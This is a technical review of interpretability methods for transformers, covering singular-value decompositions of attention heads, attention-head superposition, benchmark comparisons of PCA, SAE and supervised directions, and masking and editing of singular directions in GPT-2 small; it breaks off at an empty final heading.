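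Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from a starting value near 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining model was still too complex to read. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were tiny. Keeping 90% of the total measured helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. This estimate sums the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it ignores interactions between them. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would need fewer connections.

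### Why a large singular value need not mark a function

A head's singular terms inherit the same mixture. Term k contributes

σₖ(bᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·aⱼ)

to the virtual weight between every pair of features, unless one of the features is perpendicular to the corresponding singular vector. A single term can therefore strengthen connections the model needs and connections it would be better without.

The pentagon's matrix G has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 2.5. Each is a sum of the entries of G, weighted by the corresponding left and right singular vectors. The five wanted connections contribute 1 to this sum, and the twenty unwanted ones contribute 1.5, or 60% of the singular value.

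A singular value also doesn't depend on which inputs the model receives or how the softmax compares tokens. Merullo and colleagues saw the effect of this in GPT-2 small, where the term with the largest singular value in each inhibition head contributed almost nothing to the IOI task.

In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, by contrast, the singular values followed the importance of the feature pairs. The training target contained only wanted pairs, and the features in those pairs had become perpendicular to all the others, so the singular terms contained little interference. When both conditions hold, the size of a singular value is a reasonable guide to its term's importance. Otherwise, ranking singular terms by their measured effect on the output would be safer, although the 2026 results on effectiveness concern connections between features and do not test singular terms directly.

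Singular terms have one practical advantage over virtual weights, because an experimenter can subtract a singular term from a weight matrix. Turner and colleagues note that removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the model's own parameters. However, subtracting a singular term changes many connections at once.

A correct reading of one path can still give the wrong idea of what a feature does. One transcoder feature in the small transformer responded to newlines in repeated blocks of code. It relied on attention to detect the code, while negative direct weights stopped it from responding to other whitespace. Its largest positive direct weights came from token positions, which on their own suggested that it tracked position. But attention supplied position information with almost exactly the opposite sign, so the two roughly cancelled.

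### Functions that several heads share

Heads in the same layer can cancel or complete each other in a similar way. Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan gave a toy example in the same May 2023 collection. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens with certain skip-trigrams added, which are rules such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". The difficulty arises when there is also a rule such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that attends to 0 copies the same information in both cases, because its OV matrix acts only on the attended token, so that information does not distinguish whether 4 or 5 should follow.

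When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention-head superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained a simpler model with two heads. One head attends to the current token and predicts 4 after 1 and 5 after 2, whether or not 0 has occurred. The other head normally attends to the current token too, but outputs the exact opposite, which cancels the prediction. When 0 is present, the second head attends to it instead and outputs nothing, so the first head's prediction remains.

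This algorithm handles a large number of rules with two heads and no error. The researchers were therefore no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word, since nothing in the solution requires approximate, overlapping storage. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* drew a similar lesson, that a computation may look like superposition merely because nobody has understood it yet. But the example still shows a function that no single head performs. (In practice the trained heads did not divide the work so cleanly, and each took on both roles for some of the rules.)

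An SVD of each head would not reveal this function. The first head's OV matrix maps 1 to 4 and 2 to 5, and the second head's matrix is its negative. Their singular vectors suggest that one head promotes these continuations and the other suppresses them. But the rule depends on token 0, which appears in neither OV matrix, and it is implemented through changes in the second head's attention. The sum of the two matrices is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the pair does nothing.

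The SVD can also fail when two heads always attend to the same token. Let x be an input direction, and let y and z be perpendicular output directions of equal length. If one head has the OV matrix (y + z)xᵀ and the other has (y − z)xᵀ, together they write 2y because the z parts cancel. Each head's SVD is exact but returns an output direction 45° away from y. Deleting one head's term would halve the y part and leave a z part uncancelled. When two heads always share an attention pattern, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the model. Within the limit on each head's rank, training could move any matrix from one head to the other and change both sets of singular vectors without changing the model's behaviour.

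A later toy model produced something much closer to superposition in the original sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data from five attention functions, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. The model had to mix them into two heads. It learned a vector of two coefficients for each function, one per head, and used the same coefficients for the function's pattern and its OV matrix. In the heads' combined output, function i's attention pattern is also applied with function j's OV matrix, with a strength equal to the dot product of their coefficient vectors. Five vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so some of this interference is unavoidable. The geometry of the coefficient vectors strongly resembled that of the earlier toy models, but usually only when the OV matrices were sparse.

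There is also evidence that attention heads share functions in language models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer transformer with dictionaries of 100,000 features. Each feature could move between tokens by a weighted combination of a layer's attention patterns. When each feature was restricted to one head, two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy. Some loss was to be expected, because the restriction makes any approximation less flexible. But the restricted features also attended more often between apparently unrelated tokens, and the researchers treated the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

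He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different method, low-rank sparse attention, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, and found that about 25% of the learned attention units were spread over several heads. By that count, most functions are still mainly in one head, where an SVD is at least applied to the right matrix.

### Why many heads may reduce interference

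Using many heads may itself limit interference. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between tokens a single attention layer can store. In the simplest task, each of m items must attend to exactly one partner, so no item needs to attend to two places at once. The item embeddings overlap because they have only d dimensions, with d much smaller than m. The aim is to minimise the total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the width of each head.

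Adler's construction gives every item a random signature of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each of the head's k dimensions. An item's query contains its partner's signature, so the correct pair scores about k. Because the embeddings overlap, however, each query also picks up traces of the other items that the head serves. If the head serves B items, this noise is roughly

(B/d)√(k log m).

To keep the noise below the signal, a head's width k must grow as (B/d)² log m, where B is the number of items the head serves. A single head serving all m items therefore needs a width of about (m/d)² log m. If m/d heads serve d items each, every head needs a width of about log m, for a total of (m/d) log m. For 512 items in 16 dimensions, this makes the total width 32 times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

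The advantage of using several heads depends on competition between scores, because several narrow heads would be equivalent to one wide head if the model added their scores. Adler's main analysis keeps only the highest score from any head. In his experiments with this rule, the smallest total key dimension that worked was close to 1.19(m log m)/d, and the best number of heads rose with m/d. Several heads also outperformed one when the experiments used a softmax, and in a full transformer layer with GPT-2's token embeddings. The theoretical comparison covers only this signature construction, so a single head constructed differently might do better than the comparison suggests.

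Dividing relations among heads reduces the interference within each head, which should make its features easier to separate with the SVD. But each head in the construction still handles d relations with only about log m dimensions. For 512 items in 64 dimensions, Adler's fitted line gives six or seven heads, or roughly 80 relations per head if the relations are divided equally. In the main experiments, each head was only 5 to 24 dimensions wide at the smallest total key dimension that worked. The random signatures spread every relation over all of a head's dimensions, so the singular vectors of such a head would not match individual relations. In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, by contrast, each important pair had its own singular direction. Adler did not examine the singular vectors of the trained heads, so it is unclear which arrangement they resemble.

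### What a joint analysis would need

A joint analysis has to include attention patterns as well as weights. If several heads attend to the same token with attention weights α₁, α₂ and so on, they act on it through the combined matrix α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + …, which changes from one input to the next. In the example with y and z, equal attention gives a multiple of yxᵀ, whose SVD returns y. By contrast, placing the two OV matrices side by side and decomposing the result gives two equal singular values, which identify the plane of y and z but not y itself.

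The dictionaries of Jermyn and colleagues meet this requirement by learning, for each feature, a direction to read, a direction to write and a weight for every head. The directions may overlap, so the number of features can exceed the number of dimensions. Features with similar head weights formed meaningful groups, including one that relied mainly on known induction heads.

Even a whole layer may be too small a unit of analysis. The same researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same accuracy. Analysing each layer separately would therefore describe some features twice. Parameter decomposition could in principle avoid this, since its components can include weights from several heads and layers.

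These dictionaries take the attention patterns from the original model, so they do not explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns with pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Each pair has the same form as a singular term of a QK matrix, except that different pairs may overlap. An SVD reproduces a head's scores exactly with as many terms as the head has dimensions, so the new pairs are useful only if far fewer need to be active at once. They found it hard to match the patterns with so few active pairs. About a thousand pairs, all involved in continuing repeated sequences, accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more did not help. They suspected that a single pair of directions is too small a unit for attention scores and turned to pairs of subspaces, which are closer to the multi-vector signals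 that Franco and Crovella trace.

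## Testing the singular basis against other bases

Without a list of a language model's true features, analysts cannot check directly whether its singular vectors align with them, but they can test whether those vectors behave differently from other directions in the same space. Franco and colleagues looked in attention scores for a side effect of such alignment. Other researchers compared principal directions with those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or scored both on benchmarks. None of these tests changes the model's weights.

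### A prediction about attention scores

Suppose that the features a head uses lie along its singular vectors, and that all other features are nearly perpendicular to them. Let fᵢ be the strength of feature i in the attending token x, and gⱼ the strength of feature j in the attended token y. Term k of the attention score is then

σₖ(uₖ·x)(vₖ·y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ σₖ(uₖ·wᵢ)(vₖ·wⱼ).

If the singular vectors align with features, uₖ·wᵢ is close to zero for every feature except one, and the same holds for vₖ·wⱼ. The kth term can then be large only if both of those features are present. A head that attends to a token because of one or two feature pairs should therefore have one or two large terms, with the rest near zero. Franco and colleagues call this pattern sparse attention decomposition.

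They look for it in the singular terms of relative attention, the measure from Franco and Crovella's tracing method that subtracts the other tokens' average vector ȳ from y:

tₖ = σₖ(uₖ·x)(vₖ·(y − ȳ)).

Their first measure of sparsity comes from research on neurons in the visual cortex:

S = (mean of |tₖ|)² / (mean of tₖ²).

S equals 1 if all n terms have the same size and 1/n if only one is nonzero, so a low value means a sparse decomposition. For a head with 64 dimensions, the minimum is 1/64, or about 0.016. The second measure, N_recon, is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the full relative attention.

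The two measures can disagree because terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, 4, 3, −3 and −5, the relative attention is 4. The first term alone exceeds that, so N_recon is 1, but S is 0.95 because all five terms have similar sizes. N_recon can therefore be small even when there are other large terms that cancel.

In the toy model, where the features are known, the prediction held. When the tokens contained only one feature pair relevant to the head, the trained head's decomposition had one significant term. With two such pairs it was less sparse, and with none it remained spread over many terms. The size of each term also rose and fell with the strength of the matching features.

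Franco and colleagues then measured S at 130 points during the training of Pythia-160M, using one IOI prompt and 12 heads that an earlier study had placed in the model's IOI circuit. The average S fell during training along a curve much like that of the toy model with one feature pair. By the end, one to four singular terms were typically enough to rebuild a head's relative attention. In GPT-2, tested on 128 IOI prompts with different names, objects and sentence templates, N_recon was also small for most heads, although it varied with the head's role.

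### The rotation control

S can be low even if the singular vectors point in random directions. Each term would then be σₖ times the product of two roughly Gaussian numbers, and S would be about 0.4 if all the singular values were equal and about 0.26 if they fell exponentially from 10 to 0.6. Uneven singular values alone can therefore make a decomposition look sparser.

To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the left and right singular vectors and kept the singular values unchanged. With the rotated vectors, the decline in S over training disappeared, and the plots for individual heads no longer showed a few dominant terms. The sparsity in the trained model therefore depends on the directions of the singular vectors.

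In some heads, the largest terms came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. If a few large singular values dominated, the largest terms would come from their directions instead. A direction with a small singular value can still give a large term because the term also depends on how far the two token vectors extend along uₖ and vₖ. An analyst who examined only the top few singular directions of such a head would miss most of the reason for its attention on this prompt.

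The control rotates the singular vectors, which produces a different matrix with different attention scores. It therefore compares a trained head with a scrambled one and does not test the SVD against other ways of decomposing the same trained head.

Such alternatives are easy to find. A head turns each pair of tokens into a query vector and a key vector, and the attention score is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. In GPT-2 small this already splits the score exactly into 64 terms. Rotating all the queries and keys together changes the terms without changing any score, so there are infinitely many splits of this kind. If they typically had an S as low as that of the singular terms, the singular basis would have no special claim. (Rotary position embeddings complicate this in Pythia, because they single out pairs of coordinates.)

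### What sparsity cannot show

A sparse decomposition does not prove that each term is a feature. Suppose a head has two query features 60° apart, two perpendicular key features, and equal strengths for the two pairs. Its singular vectors are sums and differences of the features. If only the first pair is present, the relative attention of 1 splits into terms of 0.75 and 0.25. In a head with 64 dimensions, S would be 0.025, which is very sparse, and N_recon would be 2. Neither singular direction is a feature, and an analyst who took N_recon as the number of feature pairs would count two when only one is present.

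Rotation would also destroy this sparsity, because random directions would spread the score over all 64 terms. The rotation control therefore cannot distinguish a head whose singular vectors match features from one whose singular vectors combine a few features. It supports the weaker claim that the relevant signal lies in the span of a few singular vectors, which is what Franco and Crovella's circuit tracing requires.

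N_recon can also undercount features, because feature pairs that share a singular direction appear as a single term. In the toy heads with more pairs than dimensions, the shared direction was the one with the smallest singular value. This complicates the Pythia result, where some of the largest terms come from directions with small singular values. Nobody has shown that pairs share directions in the Pythia heads, but a dominant term from such a direction could combine several pairs, so it needs checking before anyone gives it a single label.

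Some of the Pythia heads did not become very sparse. Franco and colleagues suggest that more features may play a role in them. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because a dense head can be attributed to many features instead of counting as evidence against alignment. Telling a dense but aligned head from a misaligned one would require an independent estimate of how many features the head uses.

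The singular vectors might also match directions that most activations share, such as the "cone directions" of an uneven set of features. Relative attention guards against this for the attended tokens, because subtracting ȳ removes whatever they all have in common, but it makes no such subtraction for the attending token.

### Principal directions and learned dictionaries

Another approach is to compare the orthogonal directions with the directions an SAE learns. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this for Geneformer, a transformer trained on single cells, each represented as a list of its genes ranked by activity. The model's stream has 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 4,608 directions on each of the 18 layers and counted how many of those directions had a cosine above 0.7 with any of that layer's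 top 50 SVD axes. The SVD was computed on activations, so this tests PCA-like directions and does not directly test the weights.

Only 189 of 82,525 SAE features passed. Kendiukhov concludes that 99.8% of the features are "invisible to SVD". Most of that figure follows from the set-up. Fifty axes in each of 18 layers make 900 axes, so if each axis matched one feature, the largest possible share would be 1.1%. Even all 1,152 axes per layer could match only about 25%. (One axis can match several features at this threshold, since two directions within 46° of it may be perpendicular to each other, so these are not strict limits.)

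The figure of 82,525 is a sum over the dictionaries of 18 layers, and Kendiukhov chose to give each dictionary four times as many directions as the stream has dimensions. The figure therefore does not measure how many features the model has.

The number of matches per layer is more informative, because the limit is the same at every layer. At the first layer, 41 features matched an axis, which is high for only 50 axes. The number fell to 8 by the sixth layer and to 2 by the fifteenth. In this model, the leading axes are therefore often close to SAE features at the start but rarely later on.

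Kendiukhov also tested whether the genes that activate each feature most belong to a known biological group, such as a pathway. They did for 52.5% of the features that matched no axis and for 14.3% (27 of 189) of those that matched one. Differences between layers do not explain the gap, because many of the matching features come from the first layer, where the top genes of 58.6% of all features belonged to a known group. More likely, the leading axes follow broad variation between cells or genes, as do the SAE features near them. The 14.3% describes those SAE features, not the axes themselves.

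Two other comparisons in the study provide weaker evidence. The features without a matching axis account for 98.7% of the biological terms, whether counting all terms or only those that appear in one of the two groups, but they also make up 99.8% of the features. The SAEs explained 77–85% of the variance in the activations, while the top 50 axes explained only 31–38%, but an SVD with all its axes would explain all of it.

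A mismatch between the singular vectors and an SAE's features doesn't show which directions the model uses. SAEs can also fail, and they are trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, whether or not the directions they learn are the model's features.

### Detection and steering

Benchmarks score directions on what they can be used for, so they don't require a list of true features. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding a direction for a named concept. The detection test measures how well projecting onto the direction separates text with the concept from text without it. In the steering test, the experimenters use the direction to change the model's activations while it responds to an instruction. Another language model then rates the response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean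 of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

For detection, the area under the ROC curve was 0.652 for PCA and 0.695 for SAEs, where 0.5 is chance. A simple supervised method, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, reached 0.942. For steering, PCA scored 0.105, SAEs 0.165 and the supervised method 0.239. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

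"PCA" in this benchmark means only the first principal component of activations from text that contains the concept. This is a poor way to look for the concept because PCA subtracts the mean first. If the concept were equally strong in all those activations, the subtraction would remove it entirely. Only the differences among the examples remain, whereas the difference in averages uses the mean that PCA discards. The low PCA scores are therefore weak evidence about whether some other principal component, or some singular vector of a weight matrix, lies along the concept.

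A linear probe steered even worse than PCA, with a score of 0.098. This may be because the probe is trained to detect the concept, and when features overlap, moving an activation along the probe's direction also changes other features.

The way an experimenter chooses a direction also affects its score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs for this reason. They matched single SAE features to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, though still less well overall than prompting. Keeping only the best matches makes the task easier than steering towards a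 fixed list of concepts, but the result shows that a low score can come from poor labels. Principal components, which are ordered by variance and have no labels, could be underrated in a similar way.

### Locating a variable

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a set of directions carries a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The experimenters run the model on two questions and copy the activation along the chosen directions from the second run into the first. If those directions carry the position, the model should answer the first question with the option in the same position as the second question's correct answer.

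For PCA, SAEs and the raw coordinates of the activation vector, a learned mask selects which directions to copy. A supervised method instead trains a set of directions for each variable, and the simplest baseline copies the whole vector. The following percentages are for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers and sets of question pairs. ARC contains school science questions, MCQA contains questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and RAVEL contains questions about attributes of cities.

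| Directions | ARC, answer position | ARC, answer letter | MCQA, answer letter | RAVEL, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76 | 88 | 95 | 75 |
| Raw coordinates | 63 | 82 | 84 | 66 |
| PCA | 64 | 78 | 57 | 63 |
| SAE | 54 | 70 | 73 | 64 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 63 | 61 | 48 |

PCA beat SAEs on ARC, did slightly worse on RAVEL, and did much worse on the answer letter in MCQA. Mueller and colleagues suspect the MCQA result is due to having only about 100 examples. A hundred activations have at most 99 principal components, which span only a small part of a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

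The comparison with raw coordinates is the most direct test of whether PCA's axes are special, because the raw coordinates of the residual stream are roughly an arbitrary orthogonal basis, although training may give them a little meaning. PCA generally did no better than these axes. The same was true inside the four inhibition heads of GPT-2's IOI circuit, where the methods had to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity. The error for position was 2.24 with PCA, 2.22 with raw coordinates and 2.20 with the supervised directions. For identity, the errors were 2.33, 2.35 and 2.08, respectively.

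The supervised directions are orthogonal and scored best overall, so requiring orthogonality did not prevent a good result, at least when the aim was to find the subspace of one variable at a time. PCA seems to fall short because its directions are chosen to capture variance. SAE directions don't have to be orthogonal, but this did not improve their results here.

Averages over layers also matter, because a high score at one well-chosen layer is no evidence for any particular basis. At the best layer, copying the whole vector changed the answer letter correctly in 100% of ARC cases, presumably because little else at that point affected the answer.

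Some variables may not lie in a linear subspace. All the methods did poorly at finding the carried digit in two-digit addition, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models either lack such a variable or represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear functions located variables substantially better in a later competition on the same benchmark.

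### Why the rankings differ

AxBench tested PCA with one direction per concept, while MIB used a mask that could select as many as needed. If a variable occupies a plane, two principal components in that plane can represent it perfectly even if neither has a clear meaning. PCA would do well on MIB in that case, but AxBench would score only the first component. PCA's better results on MIB are therefore evidence that it finds useful subspaces, not that its individual axes are features.

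The tests also miss different errors. A direction can detect a concept by responding to something that usually accompanies it, even if the model doesn't use the direction. Steering requires the direction to affect the output without spoiling the rest of the response. Copying values between two real inputs keeps the activations closer to those the model normally produces, and experimenters don't have to choose a steering strength.

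The variance along a direction is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the activation for a concept into two parts. One part was a combination of a few directions to which the output was sensitive, and it held only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing this part with another concept's put that second concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5%. A method that ranks directions by variance could easily put the part that matters more to the output last.

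On SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, the dictionaries score higher than both principal components and neurons for reading a concept from a few directions and for describing a direction in words. But Shi and colleagues report a control in which researchers froze part of the SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 for descriptions in words, against 0.90 for normally trained ones. Much of the lead over PCA may therefore come from having many sparse, thresholded outputs rather than from learning the right directions.

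Neither AxBench nor MIB tested singular vectors of weight matrices, and the results for PCA do not carry over to them automatically.

### Controls for a claim about singular directions

If individual singular directions are meaningful, rotated directions should be less interpretable. An analyst can test this by mixing a head's own singular vectors at random and projecting the mixtures onto the vocabulary. If the resulting token lists are as coherent as those from the original vectors, the theme belongs to the head's whole subspace and the choice of axes is arbitrary.

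A comparison with random weights addresses a different objection, that the result comes from the input or the method rather than from training. Shi and colleagues describe a study of transformers trained on chess games. SAEs scored 0.48 for recovering facts about the board from the trained model but only 0.11 from one with random weights, so training mattered. However, linear probes on the random model scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the number of moves played. A direction in an untrained head could also track such a property, so an analyst who looked only at the trained head might conclude that it had learned about castling.

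The stability check repeats the decomposition after adding a little noise to the weights. It matters most for terms with small singular values, which include some of the dominant terms in Pythia. If the noise rotates a term's singular vector towards neighbouring singular vectors but leaves their common span unchanged, S and N_recon should be computed for the group as a whole.

A result on one prompt may also reflect that prompt's particular words. The Pythia measurements used a single sentence. The GPT-2 measurements used many sentences from one task with varied names and objects, which is a good start. MIB goes further by keeping a private IOI test set whose names and objects do not occur in its public data. An analyst can likewise choose the singular directions on one set of prompts and compute their share of the relative attention on another. A direction that is supposed to mark a repeated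 name should also do so in ordinary text where a name recurs.

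## Masking and editing single directions

To learn whether a model uses a direction, an experimenter has to change that direction and measure the effect on the output. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and such an intervention is required for the strongest claim, that a feature explains the network's computation. The outcome can also show whether a function is modular or distributed. A function is modular if one or a few directions of one component carry it and can be changed without disturbing other functions. It is distributed if many directions or several components share it and none carries it alone.

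### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues tested all the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small together. They fold the bias terms into the weights, as Franco and Crovella do for QK matrices, and take the SVD of each head's QK and OV matrices and of both matrices in each MLP layer. The bias gives an OV matrix a 65th singular term. (The reading vectors are perpendicular only if the extra coordinate for the bias is included, so their parts within the residual stream may overlap.)

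Each singular term gets a mask value mₖ between 0 and 1. Let x be the activation on the real prompt and x′ the activation on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly and calls for a different answer. The masked matrix outputs

Σₖ σₖuₖ vₖ·(mₖx + (1 − mₖ)x′).

A term with mask 1 processes the real prompt, and a term with mask 0 processes the corrupted one. In QK matrices, terms with mask 0 are dropped instead, because including corrupted scores would put two incompatible comparisons into one softmax.

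Training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_masked) + λ Σₖ mₖ.

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones, and the L1 penalty pushes masks towards zero. A direction counts as pruned if its mask ends at 0.01 or below.

Ahmad and colleagues used two tasks besides IOI. In the greater-than task, the model should complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. In the pronoun task, it should complete "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

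| Task | Directions pruned | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models predict the same token. The score of 0.33 on the greater-than task means that the masked model reproduces the full model poorly there. The masked model may still be correct on more than a third of the prompts, because the task has many correct answers.

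A pruned OV or MLP direction still processes the corrupted prompt, so it has not been removed. The original and corrupted prompts share most of their words, so a direction that carries only shared information can be pruned without affecting the result. The 91% for IOI therefore means that most directions carry little that distinguishes the two prompts. Replacing the pruned directions' values with zeros, or with values from unrelated text, would be a harder test.

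A single mask also tests only one combination of removals. If two terms contribute +3 and −3, a mask can drop both without changing the output, although dropping either alone would change it. The interpretability company Goodfire describes a stricter rule in parameter decomposition, which requires that unneeded components be removable in any combination.

Ahmad and colleagues report that their masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection, but the appendix they cite for the figures does not contain them. Both baselines choose among the same singular vectors, so they test which directions to keep, not whether the SVD is the right way to split the matrix. One way to test that would be to learn masks for a head's 64 query and key coordinates, which also split its scores exactly. If training pruned nearly as many of them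 at the same KL divergence, the sparsity would come from the narrowness of the task.

Name mover heads and their backups had higher average QK mask values than most other heads, which is consistent with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

### Several roles in one head

Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 9.6, a name mover, and assigned roles to three of its QK directions. The first gives a very high score to the first token of any text. The seventh separates names and objects from actions, with average scores of +3.5 for words like "Jerry" and −4.4 for words like "went". The 28th gives higher scores to names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin", for example, scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. The mask values for these directions were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, respectively.

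These roles describe attention scores on IOI prompts, and some fit loosely. The word "and" scores between 2.9 and 3.9 on the 28th direction, higher than the second "Kevin". In head 10.0, one direction favors the indirect object in 54–59% of cases, barely better than guessing between two names. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as similar to the model's own success rate, but their table lists that rate as 79%.

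The greater-than task provides a clearer contrast. On every prompt, the second singular direction in head 6.9 gives its highest score to the two digits that the answer must exceed, with an average score of 10.7. The other directions that Ahmad and colleagues list for this head average below 5 and pick out the digits less reliably. (The percentages for this head are all multiples of a sixth, so they may come from only a few prompts.) In head 9.1, five directions with a mask of 1 pick out the digits on 73–100% of prompts, and none dominates. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that head 6.9 is sharply localised and head 9.1 is distributed.

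The difference may only reflect the choice of axes. A head's scores stay the same when its queries and keys rotate together, so an analyst could rotate the first axis to lie along the query, and one term would then give the whole score. Greater-than prompts all end in much the same words, so their queries are probably similar, and one rotated axis could work for nearly all of them. In that case, each head would compute one function, with head 9.1's lying between its singular vectors and head 6.9's lying close to one of its own. Masking a rotated version of head 9.1 would show whether this is true.

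A direction can also be unnecessary even when it picks out the right token. Another direction in head 9.1 scored the digits highest on 91% of prompts, but its mask fell almost to zero.

### Editing pronouns

Ahmad and colleagues identified several OV singular directions whose top tokens are gendered pronouns. Those they list with high masks come from heads 9.7, 10.9 and 11.8. The first direction of head 10.9 has a singular value of 9, and its top tokens include "her" and "she". Its average activation, which sets how far the head writes along that direction, is −0.27 on masculine prompts and 0.65 on feminine ones.

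The activation of the first direction of head 11.7 hardly depends on the prompt, although its singular value is 22 and its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her". It averages 0.755 for masculine prompts and 0.774 for feminine ones, and the direction's mask is almost zero. When activations are multiplied by the singular values, a change of gender moves this direction's output by 0.4, compared with 8.5 for the direction in head 10.9. An analyst who relied on token lists and singular values would therefore have chosen the wrong direction. However, the near-zero mask does not prove that the model does not use this direction. The direction writes about 17 units on every prompt and might raise feminine pronouns throughout, but the mask cannot detect this because the corrupted prompt supplies almost the same value.

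Ahmad and colleagues tested the gendered directions by replacing each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. They added the resulting change to the final residual stream, either unscaled or multiplied by up to 20.

| Edit | "he" changed to "she" on masculine prompts | "she" changed to "he" on feminine prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All gendered directions, normal strength | 83.5% | 4.7% |
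| All gendered directions, doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| All gendered directions, five times | 100% | 100% |
| Directions for the prompt's own gender only, normal strength | 8.9% | 2.8% |

The paper's statement that such edits flip pronouns "with perfect accuracy" is therefore true only of amplified edits. The unmodified model prefers the correct pronoun by 2.5 logits on masculine prompts and 2.8 on feminine ones, so changing the prompt's gender shifts the difference between the two pronouns' logits by about 5.4 on average. At normal strength, editing all the directions shifts it by 3.6 on masculine prompts, about two thirds of the full change, and by 1.8 on feminine ones, about one third. The masculine result is good evidence that a few directions carry much of the gender information, but on feminine prompts most of that information must reach the output some other way.

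Amplifying the edit twentyfold moves the difference by about 44 logits, eight times as much as changing the prompt's gender does, and nothing in the model's normal behaviour corresponds to this. The edit comes after the last layer, where no later component can respond to it, and acts along directions whose token lists consist of pronouns, so a large enough push must change the pronoun. Adding the difference between the unembedding vectors for "she" and "he" would do the same without any SVD. Amplification can therefore show that a direction points towards a pronoun, but not that the model uses that direction to choose one.

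The amplified edit can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The model had wrongly answered "he" on a few feminine prompts, and the amplified edit towards "he" changed a third of those answers to "she". The edit moves the activation by a multiple of its distance to the target, so it probably pushes an activation already beyond the target in the wrong direction.

### "Superposed", "modular" and "distributed"

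Ahmad and colleagues claim in their abstract to reveal "superposed and independent computations" within a head. Singular directions are perpendicular, so the functions they found share a head but are not in superposition.

They also call the computation "not strictly modular but rather distributed" and later describe the pronoun directions as "modular, low-rank mechanisms". These statements are compatible if the first is about heads and the second is about directions. A head with several roles is not a module, though each of its directions might be. But a module must also be editable without disturbing other functions, and the reported results cover only the predicted pronoun.

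If a head does contain overlapping features, masks on its singular vectors cannot isolate them. Take the earlier example of a matrix M = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ, whose inputs are 60° apart and whose outputs are perpendicular. Its singular terms are ½(y₁ + y₂)(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ and ½(y₁ − y₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ. With masks m₁ and m₂, the matrix becomes

½(m₁ + m₂)(y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ) + ½(m₁ − m₂)(y₁x₂ᵀ + y₂x₁ᵀ).

The first part always scales both features by the same amount. The second part, which appears whenever the masks differ, sends each feature's input to the other's output. No choice of masks gives y₁x₁ᵀ alone. If a task needs only the first feature, the trained masks must either keep both directions or leave some error. An analyst who counts the kept directions may therefore report two functions where the task uses one.

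Ahmad and colleagues recognise this restriction and suggest letting the directions shift slightly during training. They also acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as causally relevant subroutines, and they do not claim to have established what each direction causes. Their method analyses each matrix separately, so it can miss functions that arise from interactions between components. They tested it only on GPT-2 small, using standard tasks.

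### Edits that open an unused pathway

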